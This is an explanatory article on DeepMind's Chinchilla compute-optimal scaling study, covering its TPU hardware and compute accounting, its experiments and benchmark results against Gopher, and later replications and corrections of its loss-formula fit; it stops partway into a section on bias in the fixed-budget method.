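# Chinchilla: compute-optimal training on Google's TPU v3 and v4

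## The compute budget and the Google chips that trained Gopher and Chinchilla

Chinchilla is a language model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, presented in March 2022. DeepMind built it to test how large a language model should be, and how much text it should train on, given a fixed amount of computation. A larger model needs more computation for every word of text, so under a fixed limit it must train on less text. Most developers at the time, following a 2020 rule that favoured large models, were enlarging their models while leaving the text at around 300 billion word pieces. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion word pieces. Chinchilla used roughly the same computation with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test.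 *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment.

The comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla works only if their compute budgets were about equal. They were, though less exactly than the phrase "same compute budget" suggests.

### Counting the budget

A model's parameters (N) are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. Its tokens (D) are the word pieces it trains on, which came from a vocabulary of 32,000 for both Gopher and Chinchilla. D counts every token processed in training, including repeats. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the compute budget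 (C) is the total number of FLOPs available for training.

Hoffmann and colleagues treat the loss as a function L(N, D) and look for the N and D that minimize it for a fixed number of FLOPs, C. A model with those values is compute-optimal. Developers often know C in advance because they know how many chips they have and for how long. They can typically train a very large model only once, so they need to choose good values of N and D before they start.

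A rule of thumb, C ≈ 6ND, relates C to N and D. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total. This takes 2 FLOPs per parameter per token. The backward pass then works out how to change each parameter to reduce the loss. It uses one multiplication and one addition per parameter to find how the loss depends on that parameter, and another of each to carry the error back to the previous layer. This takes 4 FLOPs per parameter per token, bringing the total to 6.

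The 6ND rule omits some operations, mainly those that compare tokens with one another in the attention layers. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore also counted operations layer by layer. For models of between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, their count was between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. The same calculation with the published dimensions of Gopher and Chinchilla gives slightly less than 6ND for both.

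| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 1.1 | 20 |
| FLOPs by 6ND | 5.04 × 10²³ | 5.88 × 10²³ |
| FLOPs layer by layer (own calculation from the published dimensions) | about 4.75 × 10²³ | about 5.7 × 10²³ |

On either count Chinchilla had more computation than Gopher, by 17% with the simple rule and by about 20% layer by layer.

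Two other figures for Gopher's training compute are in circulation. Hoffmann and colleagues based their predictions on a Gopher budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs, but don't show how they calculated it. That figure is within about 2% of Chinchilla's 6ND and higher than both of the Gopher counts in the table. They also mention 6.3 × 10²³ and attribute the difference to a slightly more accurate calculation. The larger number matches the 6.31 × 10²³ FLOPs that Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) report in Gopher's own paper, *Scaling Language Models*. Their total includes operations that the chips repeated to save memory, which add 33%. Without them, about 4.7 × 10²³ remains, in good agreement with the layer-by-layer count. Chinchilla's 5.88 × 10²³ doesn't include such repeats, so comparing it with 6.3 × 10²³ for Gopher wrongly suggests that Gopher used more compute.

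The gap of 17% to 20% is small compared with the fourfold difference in model size, but it favours Chinchilla, so "the same budget" is best read as "about the same budget".

### TPU v3 and TPU v4

A compute budget equals the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each, the share of that speed the run achieves (the utilisation), and the length of the run in seconds. DeepMind used Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which Google designs for machine learning. Google does not sell TPUs, but it rents some out through its cloud service.

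Most of a TPU's work in training a language model is matrix multiplication, which it does on square grids of 128 by 128 multipliers. The numbers are in a 16-bit format, bfloat16, that gives up precision in order to cover a wide range of magnitudes. A pod is a group of TPUs with a fast network of their own. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023), in *TPU v4*, compare the two generations that matter here:

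| | TPU v3 | TPU v4 |
|---|---|---|
| In production since | 2018 | 2020 |
| Peak speed per chip (bfloat16) | 123 trillion FLOPs a second | 275 trillion FLOPs a second |
| Memory per chip | 32 GiB | 32 GiB |
| Memory bandwidth | 900 GB a second | 1,200 GB a second |
| Mean power on production work | 220 W | 170 W |
| Largest pod | 1,024 chips | 4,096 chips |
| Network | two-dimensional grid, fixed | three-dimensional grid, reconfigurable |

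TPU v4 has twice as many multiplier grids as v3 and an 11% faster clock, which accounts for the higher peak. The larger change was in the network. Each rack holds 64 chips in a 4 × 4 × 4 cube, connected by ordinary electrical cables. Signals between racks travel as light through 48 optical switches, which use tiny movable mirrors to redirect a connection in milliseconds. When a machine fails, the operators can swap in another rack without moving any cables, which matters because a training run normally needs all its chips to work at once. On v3, a job needed a block of adjacent idle chips, and nobody could use a new pod until all 1,024 chips and their cables were installed and tested.

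Jouppi and colleagues found that v4 was on average 2.1 times as fast as v3 across Google's production applications, with 2.7 times the performance per watt. Those averages leave out large language models. Google had not optimised its language models for v3, whose fixed two-dimensional network made it hard to divide such models efficiently, so the speedup is at best indirect evidence about Gopher or Chinchilla. PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, sustained 57.8% of v4's peak speed over 50 days. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives the peak speed of a 9,216-chip pod of Ironwood, the 2025 TPU, as 21.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs a second, about 19 times that of a v4 pod.

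### How DeepMind split Gopher across 4,096 chips

Gopher was far too big for one chip. Each of its 280 billion parameters took up 2 bytes. The training algorithm, Adam, also keeps two running averages per parameter, which it uses to calculate how far to move that parameter at each step, and these took 4 bytes each. That makes 10 bytes per parameter and 2.8 trillion bytes in total, which is the 2.5 TiB that Rae and colleagues report. A TPU v3 chip has two cores with 16 GiB of memory each, so holding Gopher's training state takes at least 160 cores, or 80 chips, with no room left for the intermediate results of the computation.

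DeepMind trained Gopher on 4,096 TPU v3 chips, the equivalent of four full pods. Inside each pod it combined data parallelism with model parallelism. In data parallelism, groups of chips process different pieces of text at the same time, then pool the parameter changes each group has calculated. In model parallelism, several chips share a layer, each holding a slice of its matrices. Both create heavy traffic between chips, but the network inside a pod is fast enough that together they added only about 10% overhead to Gopher's training.

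Connections between pods are slower, so DeepMind used pipelining there. The model's layers are split into a series of stages, and each stage passes its results to the next. This needs much less communication, but it wastes some time because stages sit idle while they wait for results from their neighbours. The later stages wait at the start of each batch of text, and the earlier ones wait in the middle, until the backward pass reaches them.

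Memory was still tight, so the chips discarded many of the intermediate results from the forward pass and recomputed them when the backward pass needed them, a technique called rematerialisation. This amounts to running the forward pass a second time, which adds 2 FLOPs per parameter per token to the usual 6 and accounts for the extra 33% in Gopher's own FLOP count.

Rae and colleagues also measured where the chips' time went. The main matrix multiplications took 51%, rematerialisation 17%, pipelining 9%, attention 8%, model parallelism 7%, parameter updates 3% and everything else 5%. These shares are for batches of 6 million tokens. DeepMind began the run with batches of 3 million, at which pipelining and parameter updates took about twice as large a share. A good part of Gopher's hardware time was due to its size, and a smaller model could avoid some of it.

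Gopher's training run lasted 920 hours, just over 38 days, in November and December 2020 at a Google data centre in Georgia. Rae and colleagues estimate its net emissions at 380 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, compared with 552 tonnes for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. Their estimate assumes 283 watts per chip and is consistent with all 4,096 chips running for the full 920 hours, or about 3.8 million chip-hours. At peak speed, the chips could have done 1.67 × 10²⁴ FLOPs in that time. Gopher's training compute, by the 6ND formula, is 30% of that. Including the repeated operations raises the figure to 38%, but the lower figure is the better guide to how long a training run of a given size will take.

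### What DeepMind disclosed about Chinchilla's run

Hoffmann and colleagues state that they trained all the models in their analysis on "TPUv3/TPUv4", but they give no chip count, training time, energy use or cost. Their statement also covers the hundreds of smaller models in the study, so it doesn't establish whether Chinchilla itself ran on v3, v4 or both. They made their models slightly less deep than earlier research recommended because shallower models ran faster on their chips. Computational efficiency was also one of their reasons for choosing 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens for Chinchilla.

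Chinchilla's training setup was close to Gopher's, but DeepMind added a more precise 4-byte copy of every parameter, bringing the estimated memory requirement to about 14 bytes per parameter. For 70 billion parameters, that comes to about 0.9 TiB, equal to the memory of about 57 TPU v3 cores, or about 29 chips of either generation. Chinchilla's training state would therefore have fitted easily in a single pod, and DeepMind could have done without pipelining if it kept the run within one pod.

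Training time is more speculative because the number of chips and their utilisation are both assumptions. The figures below use the 6ND estimate of Chinchilla's training compute, 5.88 × 10²³ FLOPs, and the chips' published peak speeds.

| Assumed hardware | Assumed utilisation | Estimated training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 TPU v4 chips | 60% | about 10 days |
| 3,072 TPU v4 chips | 60% | about 13 days |
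| 4,096 TPU v3 chips | 50% | about 27 days |
| 4,096 TPU v3 chips | 30%, as for Gopher | about 45 days |

The 10-day figure requires every chip in a v4 pod, and Google's engineers found it much easier to schedule jobs of about 3,000 chips. For v3, 50% looks optimistic given what Gopher achieved. Chinchilla's smaller memory needs should have reduced the time lost to rematerialisation and pipelining, but its batches were half the size of Gopher's, and small batches make a large run less efficient. If Chinchilla did run on v3, the true figure seems most likely to be between the two v3 estimates.

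The research group Epoch AI estimates that Gopher's training run cost about $600,000 in 2023 dollars, but it does not list Chinchilla. The estimate covers energy and the value that the hardware lost during the run, but not staff or preliminary experiments. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) explain the method behind such figures in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. Because TPUs have no sale price, they averaged a likely manufacturing cost with the price of a comparable graphics chip and arrived at roughly $5,000 per TPU. They consider their results for TPU-trained models uncertain by a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of $120,000 to $3 million for Gopher. Estimates from cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average. For PaLM, the published figures range from Epoch AI's $3 million to the $8 million in AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index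 Report 2023* (2023). Scaling Gopher's $600,000 by the ratio of the two models' compute budgets would give about $700,000 for Chinchilla if it ran on the same chips at the same utilisation. That figure would carry at least the same fivefold uncertainty.

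## The 2022 experiments: 400 smaller runs and one full-scale test

DeepMind set out to test a rule from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). In that paper, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured how the loss falls as a language model gets more parameters, text or compute. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, excluding the embeddings (the table that turns each token into numbers). They found power laws, in which multiplying one quantity by ten always multiplies another by the same factor.

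For a compute budget C, "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27. These scaling exponents, a and b, add up to 1 because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. With ten times the compute, the best model is about 5.5 times larger and trained on about 1.8 times as many tokens. The paper suggested that "big models may be more important than big data." Model size grows faster because larger models reached any given loss after seeing less text, so reaching a low loss with the least compute meant training a very large model and stopping well before its loss levelled off.

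Kaplan and colleagues also warned that the trends could not continue indefinitely. At large enough compute budgets, their compute formula predicted a lower loss than was possible under their data formula. They estimated that this conflict would begin at roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOPs, uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. Gopher's budget falls within that range.

A list by Hoffmann and colleagues shows how little the amount of text varied among large models before Chinchilla:

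| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The list also includes LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. The preprint lists 168 billion training tokens for it, but the published version lists 768 billion, which would make LaMDA an exception to the pattern.

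### Two ways to find the best size by experiment

DeepMind trained over 400 models, ranging from under 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to over 400 billion tokens. It estimated the exponents in three ways, two of which involved determining the best model size directly from the training runs.

The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it during training, and DeepMind lowered it tenfold along a cosine curve. The final loss was noticeably worse if this schedule was more than about 25% longer than the run. Stopping a run partway through a long schedule therefore makes short training look less effective than it is. DeepMind gave this as its main explanation for why its answer differed from the 2020 rule.

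For the training-curve method, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of fixed sizes, from 70 million to over 10 billion parameters. They trained each size for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest, with a learning-rate schedule matched to each length. They then smoothed and interpolated the loss curves to get the loss of every run at every level of compute it had passed through. At each of 1,500 levels, they picked the run with the lowest loss and noted its size and the number of tokens it had processed so far. Power laws fitted to those points had exponents of 0.50 for both size and tokens. All the lowest-loss points came from the last 15% of a run, as one would expect if a schedule works best when it matches the training length.

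The fixed-budget method used nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. For each budget, DeepMind trained models of many sizes, giving each one as many tokens as the budget allowed. Very small models can't make good use of all that text, and very large ones use up the budget before they have learned much, so the final loss plotted against size forms a valley. The researchers fitted a parabola to each valley and took its lowest point as the best size. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.49, and the best number of tokens as compute to the power 0.51. This method is the more direct of the two because it uses only finished runs, but it has fewer data points and relies on the parabola fitting well. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) describes systematic biases in fits of this kind.

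To test whether the result depended on the training data, DeepMind repeated the fixed-budget method on C4, a collection of web pages, and on computer code from GitHub. The optimal model size grew as compute to the power of 0.50 on C4 and 0.53 on GitHub. Code and web prose are very different, so this is decent evidence that near-equal scaling of model size and data isn't specific to one data mixture. However, both collections were parts of DeepMind's own dataset, and the tokenizer was the same.

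### The loss formula and its optimum

DeepMind's third method was to fit one formula to the final losses from all of these runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, even with perfect training. B/D^β is the penalty for training on a limited amount of text, with a limited number of updates. A and B set the size of the two penalties, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

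With a fixed budget, D = C/6N. Substituting this leaves N as the only choice:

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the first penalty and raises the second. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Suppose a developer makes the model 1% larger and so has to train it on about 1% less text. The parameter penalty falls by about α% of its value and the data penalty rises by about β% of its value. At the optimum these changes cancel out. Solving for N and D gives

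N = G(C/6)^a and D = (1/G)(C/6)^b

where a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)).

E drops out, so the unpredictability of text doesn't affect the best split. The exponents a and b depend only on α and β. If α and β are equal, a and b are both 0.5, and with ten times the compute, the best model has √10, or about 3.2, times as many parameters and trains on 3.2 times as many tokens. Doubling both takes four times the compute. DeepMind's fit had α slightly larger than β, which gave exponents of 0.46 for size and 0.54 for tokens. With ten times the compute, the best model would then be 2.9 times larger and train on 3.5 times as many tokens.

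Hoffmann and colleagues searched for the best-fitting constants from a grid of 4,500 starting points, using an error measure (the Huber loss) that limits the influence of outliers. Many of the runs with small budgets counted as outliers, so the large runs had more weight in the fit.

### Predictions for Gopher's budget

The three methods gave these predictions for a budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs, DeepMind's figure for Gopher:

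| Method | Exponent for size (a) | Exponent for tokens (b) | Best model size | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 63 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 40 billion | about 2.4 trillion (own calculation) |
| 2020 rule | 0.73 | 0.27 | about 480 billion (own extrapolation) | about 200 billion (own extrapolation) |

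The last row is a rough estimate because it scales up the model size that DeepMind derived from the 2020 rule for 10²¹ FLOPs. It still suggests that Gopher, which now looks far too big, was small by that rule's standards.

All of these are extrapolations. The largest budget in the fixed-budget experiments was about 190 times smaller than Gopher's, and across a gap that large, a small difference in the exponent has a large effect on the result. The agreement between the methods is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the loss formula uses the same runs as the other two. Hoffmann and colleagues report an 80% range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the formula's size exponent, which Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling* calls implausibly narrow.

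DeepMind first tested its answer against the 2020 rule in a small experiment, at 10²¹ FLOPs. For that budget, the optimal model had 4.68 billion parameters according to the 2020 rule and 2.86 billion according to the training-curve method. DeepMind trained models with 4.74 and 2.80 billion parameters, using the same batch size, learning rate and ratio of depth to width. If training compute is estimated as six times parameters times tokens, the larger model was trained on about 35 billion tokens and the smaller one on about 60 billion. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. The comparison was well controlled, but it didn't test extrapolation to larger budgets, because 10²¹ FLOPs is within the range DeepMind had already used to fit its curves.

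### Where "20 tokens per parameter" comes from

The best-known number from this work is 20 training tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues never state it as a rule. It comes from two places. Chinchilla's own ratio is exactly 20, and the projections of the training-curve method stay close to it:

| Parameters | Tokens, by training curves | Ratio | Tokens, by loss formula | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
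| 400 million | 8.0 billion | 20 | 9.2 billion | 23 |
| 1 billion | 20.2 billion | 20 | 27.1 billion | 27 |
| 10 billion | 205.1 billion | 21 | 410.1 billion | 41 |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 22 | 4.1 trillion | 61 |

The best ratio of training tokens to parameters stays constant only if both scale with the compute budget by the same exponent. With the loss formula's exponents, the ratio rises with the budget, and by 67 billion parameters it is three times the well-known figure of 20. Even the paper's main projections are approximate. For a model with 175 billion parameters, the paper gives 3.7 trillion tokens in a table and over 4.2 trillion in the text.

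PaLM came out shortly after Chinchilla and beat it on a range of tasks with several times the compute. In *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) predicted that the best model for PaLM's budget would have had 140 billion parameters and been trained on 3 trillion tokens, whereas PaLM had 540 billion parameters and 768 billion tokens. The predicted optimum is about 21 tokens per parameter, close to Chinchilla's ratio. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives 20 tokens per parameter as the rule of thumb, with the caveat that it is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget.

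### Chinchilla against Gopher

For the full-scale test, DeepMind chose 70 billion parameters, at the top of the range that its methods had predicted. Chinchilla has 80 layers, the same number as Gopher, but each is half as wide. These were the main results in 2022:

| Test | What it measures | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam questions in 57 subjects | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench (62 tasks) | varied reasoning and language tasks | 65.1% | 54.4% |
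| RACE-h | high-school reading comprehension | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| Natural Questions (64 examples given) | factual questions, answered from memory | 35.5% | 28.2% |
| TruthfulQA (no examples given) | questions that invite common misconceptions | 43.6% | 29.5% |
| LAMBADA | predicting the last word of a passage | 77.4% | 74.5% |
| HellaSwag | common-sense sentence completion | 80.8% | 79.2% |
| PIQA | everyday physical reasoning | 81.8% | 81.8% |

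On MMLU, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, the same in two and worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. Its average was the best on record at the time and already exceeded the 63.4% that a group of forecasters had expected the best model to reach by June 2023. On BIG-bench, it did worse than Gopher on four of the 62 tasks, in some cases by a lot. For example, its accuracy at detecting dark humour was 66.2%, against Gopher's 83.1%.

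Chinchilla also beat the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on LAMBADA and on all but one of the common-sense tests for which both had results. Megatron-Turing NLG used nearly one and a half times as much training compute, according to the 6ND estimate. It was trained on different data, so this comparison is less controlled than the one with Gopher.

Chinchilla's gains over Gopher did not extend to toxicity. An automatic classifier gave Chinchilla's unprompted text an average toxicity score of 0.087 and Gopher's 0.081, a difference that Hoffmann and colleagues consider negligible.

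### How much the full-scale test can support

These results are strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its compute budget, but much weaker evidence of how large it should have been. DeepMind had only two comparable models at this scale, so 40 or 100 billion parameters might have been better still.

With DeepMind's original constants, which later work revised, the loss formula predicts a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. For a 40-billion-parameter model with Chinchilla's compute budget, it predicts about 1.93. On this estimate, the loss is nearly flat between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and a single run at either size would have beaten Gopher. About a fifth of the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla comes from Chinchilla's somewhat larger budget.

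DeepMind trained Chinchilla only once because of the cost. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that the breadth of the tests gives a reasonable picture of its performance. Luck in that single run seems unlikely to explain the results. DeepMind trained five models of 1.1 billion parameters on different random samples of the data, and their losses had a standard deviation of 0.0026, about a twentieth of the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. Large runs may be less predictable than small ones, but probably not by enough to account for that gap.

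A more serious concern is that Chinchilla's training recipe was better. Gopher used the Adam training algorithm, while Chinchilla used AdamW, a variant that differs in how it pulls parameters slightly towards zero. Gopher also stored its parameters only in bfloat16, which keeps so few digits that ordinary rounding erases any change smaller than a few thousandths of a parameter's value. DeepMind tried to prevent this by rounding up or down at random, so that small changes would survive on average. According to Rae and colleagues, many of Gopher's parameters still went many steps without changing, which hurt performance. Chinchilla avoided this by keeping a more precise copy of every parameter.

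Hoffmann and colleagues tested both changes on a model with 680 million parameters, and Chinchilla's setup clearly beat Gopher's. In a separate comparison at 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters, AdamW also beat Adam, though only after about 80% of training. These experiments confirm that some of Chinchilla's advantage did not come from its size or the amount of text. How much is unknown, because nobody retrained Gopher with Chinchilla's setup. The comparison at 10²¹ FLOPs helps here because the smaller model won without any advantage in batch size or learning rate.

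The tokenizer and data mix probably mattered less. Chinchilla's and Gopher's vocabularies share 94.15% of their tokens. Chinchilla's tokenizer doesn't standardise special characters, and DeepMind found that this particularly helped with mathematics and chemistry. Books rose from 27% of Gopher's training text to 30% of Chinchilla's, while MassiveWeb, DeepMind's own web collection, fell from 48% to 45%.

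Training on more text also makes a model more likely to have already seen the test material. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated Chinchilla's scores on tests of plain text prediction, where it beat Gopher on every part of a large benchmark called the Pile. They put more weight on MMLU, BIG-bench and the question-answering and common-sense tests, where they considered leakage less of a concern. DeepMind had removed training documents that closely resembled the older tests, and BIG-bench includes some tasks designed around new problems that shouldn't appear in existing text. Chinchilla's lead was larger on BIG-bench than on MMLU, which uses real exam questions. If leakage explained most of the gain, one would expect the opposite, although the two tests differ in many other ways.

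Roughly a tenth of Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens were repeats (own calculation), because the full run went through Wikipedia 3.4 times and MassiveWeb 1.24 times. The experiments behind the prediction used less than one pass through the data, and DeepMind left training on repeated text to future work. If repeated text is less useful than new text, the repeats would have slightly reduced Chinchilla's performance, so they can't explain its lead.

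All three methods assume that the best model size follows a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and the full-scale test couldn't settle whether that assumption holds. Hoffmann and colleagues found that their data bent slightly. When they fitted separate lines to the first, middle and last thirds of the lowest-loss points from the training curves, the projections differed. The best size appeared to grow more slowly at high budgets. They also used this to explain why the loss formula, which gave those budgets more weight, predicted a lower size of 40 billion parameters. They did not model the curvature, but they noted that it could mean even smaller models are optimal for large budgets.

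## Replications and corrections since 2022

Researchers have since challenged three parts of the Chinchilla result. Kaplan and DeepMind disagreed about the scaling exponents, and most later work supports DeepMind. The ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter also depends on the constants A and B in the loss formula, so two studies can find the same exponents and still recommend very different amounts of text. DeepMind fitted the formula's constants badly in 2022, and researchers still dispute whether the formula has the right form.

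### Why the 2020 rule gave a different answer

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues (2020) mainly to the earlier team's failure to match the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. They showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes which model size is best. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation with over 900 training runs, using models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They reproduced the 2020 result, then corrected its flaws step by step.

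| Setup | Exponent for size (a) | Best size for Chinchilla's budget | Best tokens per parameter, over the budgets tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 study | 0.84 | 3 trillion | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer counted | 0.71 | 787 billion | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup also shortened | 0.60 | 292 billion | 7 to 50 |
| Learning-rate decay also matched to each run | 0.57 | 183 billion | 10 to 39 |
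| Optimiser tuned, with no decay | 0.50 | 77 billion | 14 to 16 |

Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.88, then lowered it to the familiar 0.73 with a correction for batch size. The reproduction by Porian and colleagues starts well above 0.73 because it starts with the uncorrected version. When they reproduced the corrected version, they got 0.72.

The 2020 study didn't count the last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understates the computation by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. This shrinks a small model's apparent size and compute by the same factor, which pulls down the low end of the trend line and makes the line steeper.

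During warmup, the learning rate climbs from near zero to its peak. In the 2020 study this took 1.57 billion tokens for every model. Small models should have trained on about that much text or less in total, so they needed extra text to get past the warmup. The measured best token count was therefore too high at small compute budgets and grew too slowly with compute, which made the best model size seem to grow too fast. Porian and colleagues instead set the warmup to one token per parameter.

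DeepMind was right that the 2020 runs had hardly any learning-rate decay. Kaplan and colleagues spread the decay over 131 billion tokens, while the best run at each compute budget in the reproduction used at most 10 billion. But matching the decay to each run only moved the exponent for optimal model size from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final setup reached 0.50 with a constant learning rate. Decay lowered the loss substantially but apparently had little effect on which model size was best.

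The last correction was to the optimiser settings. With batches fixed at about 524,000 tokens, the small models got only a few hundred updates, so Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and one setting of AdamW separately for each model size. They tuned these for runs at 20 tokens per parameter, which could have biased the result towards DeepMind's, but a further check suggested that this made little difference. A bigger weakness is that they had to extrapolate to Chinchilla's compute budget, which is about 23,000 times their largest. Their estimate of 77 billion parameters is therefore much rougher than its 95% range of 70 to 86 billion implies.

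Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly through algebra. They assumed that DeepMind's loss formula was correct and worked out what Kaplan and colleagues would have measured by leaving out the embeddings. From the dimensions of DeepMind's models, they estimated that

total parameters ≈ N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N is the number of non-embedding parameters. Embeddings make up half of a model with about 10 million other parameters, but almost none of a very large one. Pearce and Song then simulated 20 models over the 2020 study's range of sizes. The exponent came out at 0.74 with DeepMind's constants and 0.78 with Epoch AI's corrected ones, both close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five tiny models, of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without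 the embeddings. Matching the learning-rate schedule to several run lengths raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, although DeepMind's explanation implies that it should fall.

Both studies conclude that the 2020 way of counting distorted the results for small models, that the learning-rate schedule doesn't explain the gap, and that the true exponent is about 0.5. Pearce and Song find that the counting explains the whole gap, while Porian and colleagues find that it accounts for 0.13 of a total drop of 0.34. They differ partly because Pearce and Song compare their result with the corrected 0.73, while Porian and colleagues start from the uncorrected figure, which includes the batch-size problem. Porian and colleagues probably explain the 2020 error better, since they reproduce more of the original setup.

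### The faulty loss formula

DeepMind's loss formula predicted a smaller optimal model than its other two methods did, which DeepMind attributed to curvature in its data. Epoch AI found a simpler cause in how DeepMind had fitted the formula.

Epoch AI recovered data for 245 of the training runs from a chart in DeepMind's paper. It read each model's size and compute from the position of its dot, and the loss, to within about 0.01, from the dot's colour. It excluded five runs that had very little training text for their model size and unusually high losses, then fitted DeepMind's formula to the other 240. The new constants fitted the data much better than the published ones.

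DeepMind's search for the best constants in its scaling law ended too early. Its software stopped once further improvements became smaller than a preset tolerance, and DeepMind had averaged the error over all the runs instead of adding it up, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller. Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the Chinchilla paper, confirmed this in 2024. One of the replication's authors wrote on the forum Hacker News that making the same mistake reproduces DeepMind's law exactly.

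The early stop also explains why DeepMind's error bars were implausibly narrow. DeepMind estimated the error by refitting the formula to random resamples of its runs, but each search barely moved from its starting point. Epoch AI's 80% range for the size exponent is about 50 times wider. Epoch AI estimates that a range as narrow as DeepMind's would have required about 600,000 training runs.

DeepMind also rounded the constants too far. The value of β is 0.2849 in comments in the paper's source files but 0.28 in the published text. For a run on 100 billion tokens, that rounding alone raises the data penalty by 13%.

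The effect on the best model is easy to work out for DeepMind's Gopher budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs. With the refitted constants, αA/βB is 167.6/762.9, or 0.220. Raising this to the power 1/(α + β), or 1/0.7136, gives G = 0.120. C/6 is 9.6 × 10²², and the size exponent is 0.3658/0.7136 = 0.513, so

N = 0.120 × (9.6 × 10²²)^0.513 ≈ 72 billion

D = 9.6 × 10²² / 72 billion ≈ 1.3 trillion

The same calculation with each set of constants gives:

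| | Published, rounded | Published, unrounded | Epoch AI's refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Best size | 32 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Best number of tokens | 3.0 trillion | 2.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 93 | 59 | 18 |

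The unrounded constants reproduce DeepMind's prediction of 40 billion parameters, so DeepMind presumably used them in its calculations. The rounded constants printed in the paper give an even smaller model. The refit predicts a model almost exactly the size of Chinchilla, which resolves the conflict with the other two methods, though all three rely on the same training runs.

These differences affect the size of the model more than its loss. According to the refitted formula, an optimally sized model could use about 20% less compute to reach the same loss as a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 3.0 trillion tokens (own calculation). Still, Epoch AI notes that many later studies, including some of its own, relied on the published constants, because the formula predicts the loss for any combination of model size and amount of training text.

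For budgets of 10²⁶ FLOPs or more, the refit is consistent with optimal ratios anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

The formula also leaves out batch size. Schaipp (2026) notes in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* that DeepMind chose its batch sizes by rules of thumb and didn't study how they affected the scaling analysis. Schaipp replaces the data penalty with separate penalties for batch size and the number of updates. The new formula reduces to DeepMind's at the best batch size, so it extends the original.

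### Bias in the fixed-budget method

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* shows that DeepMind's fixed-budget method, which fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget, can give the wrong optimum even on noise-free data. Meta, DeepSeek and many other developers have used this method.

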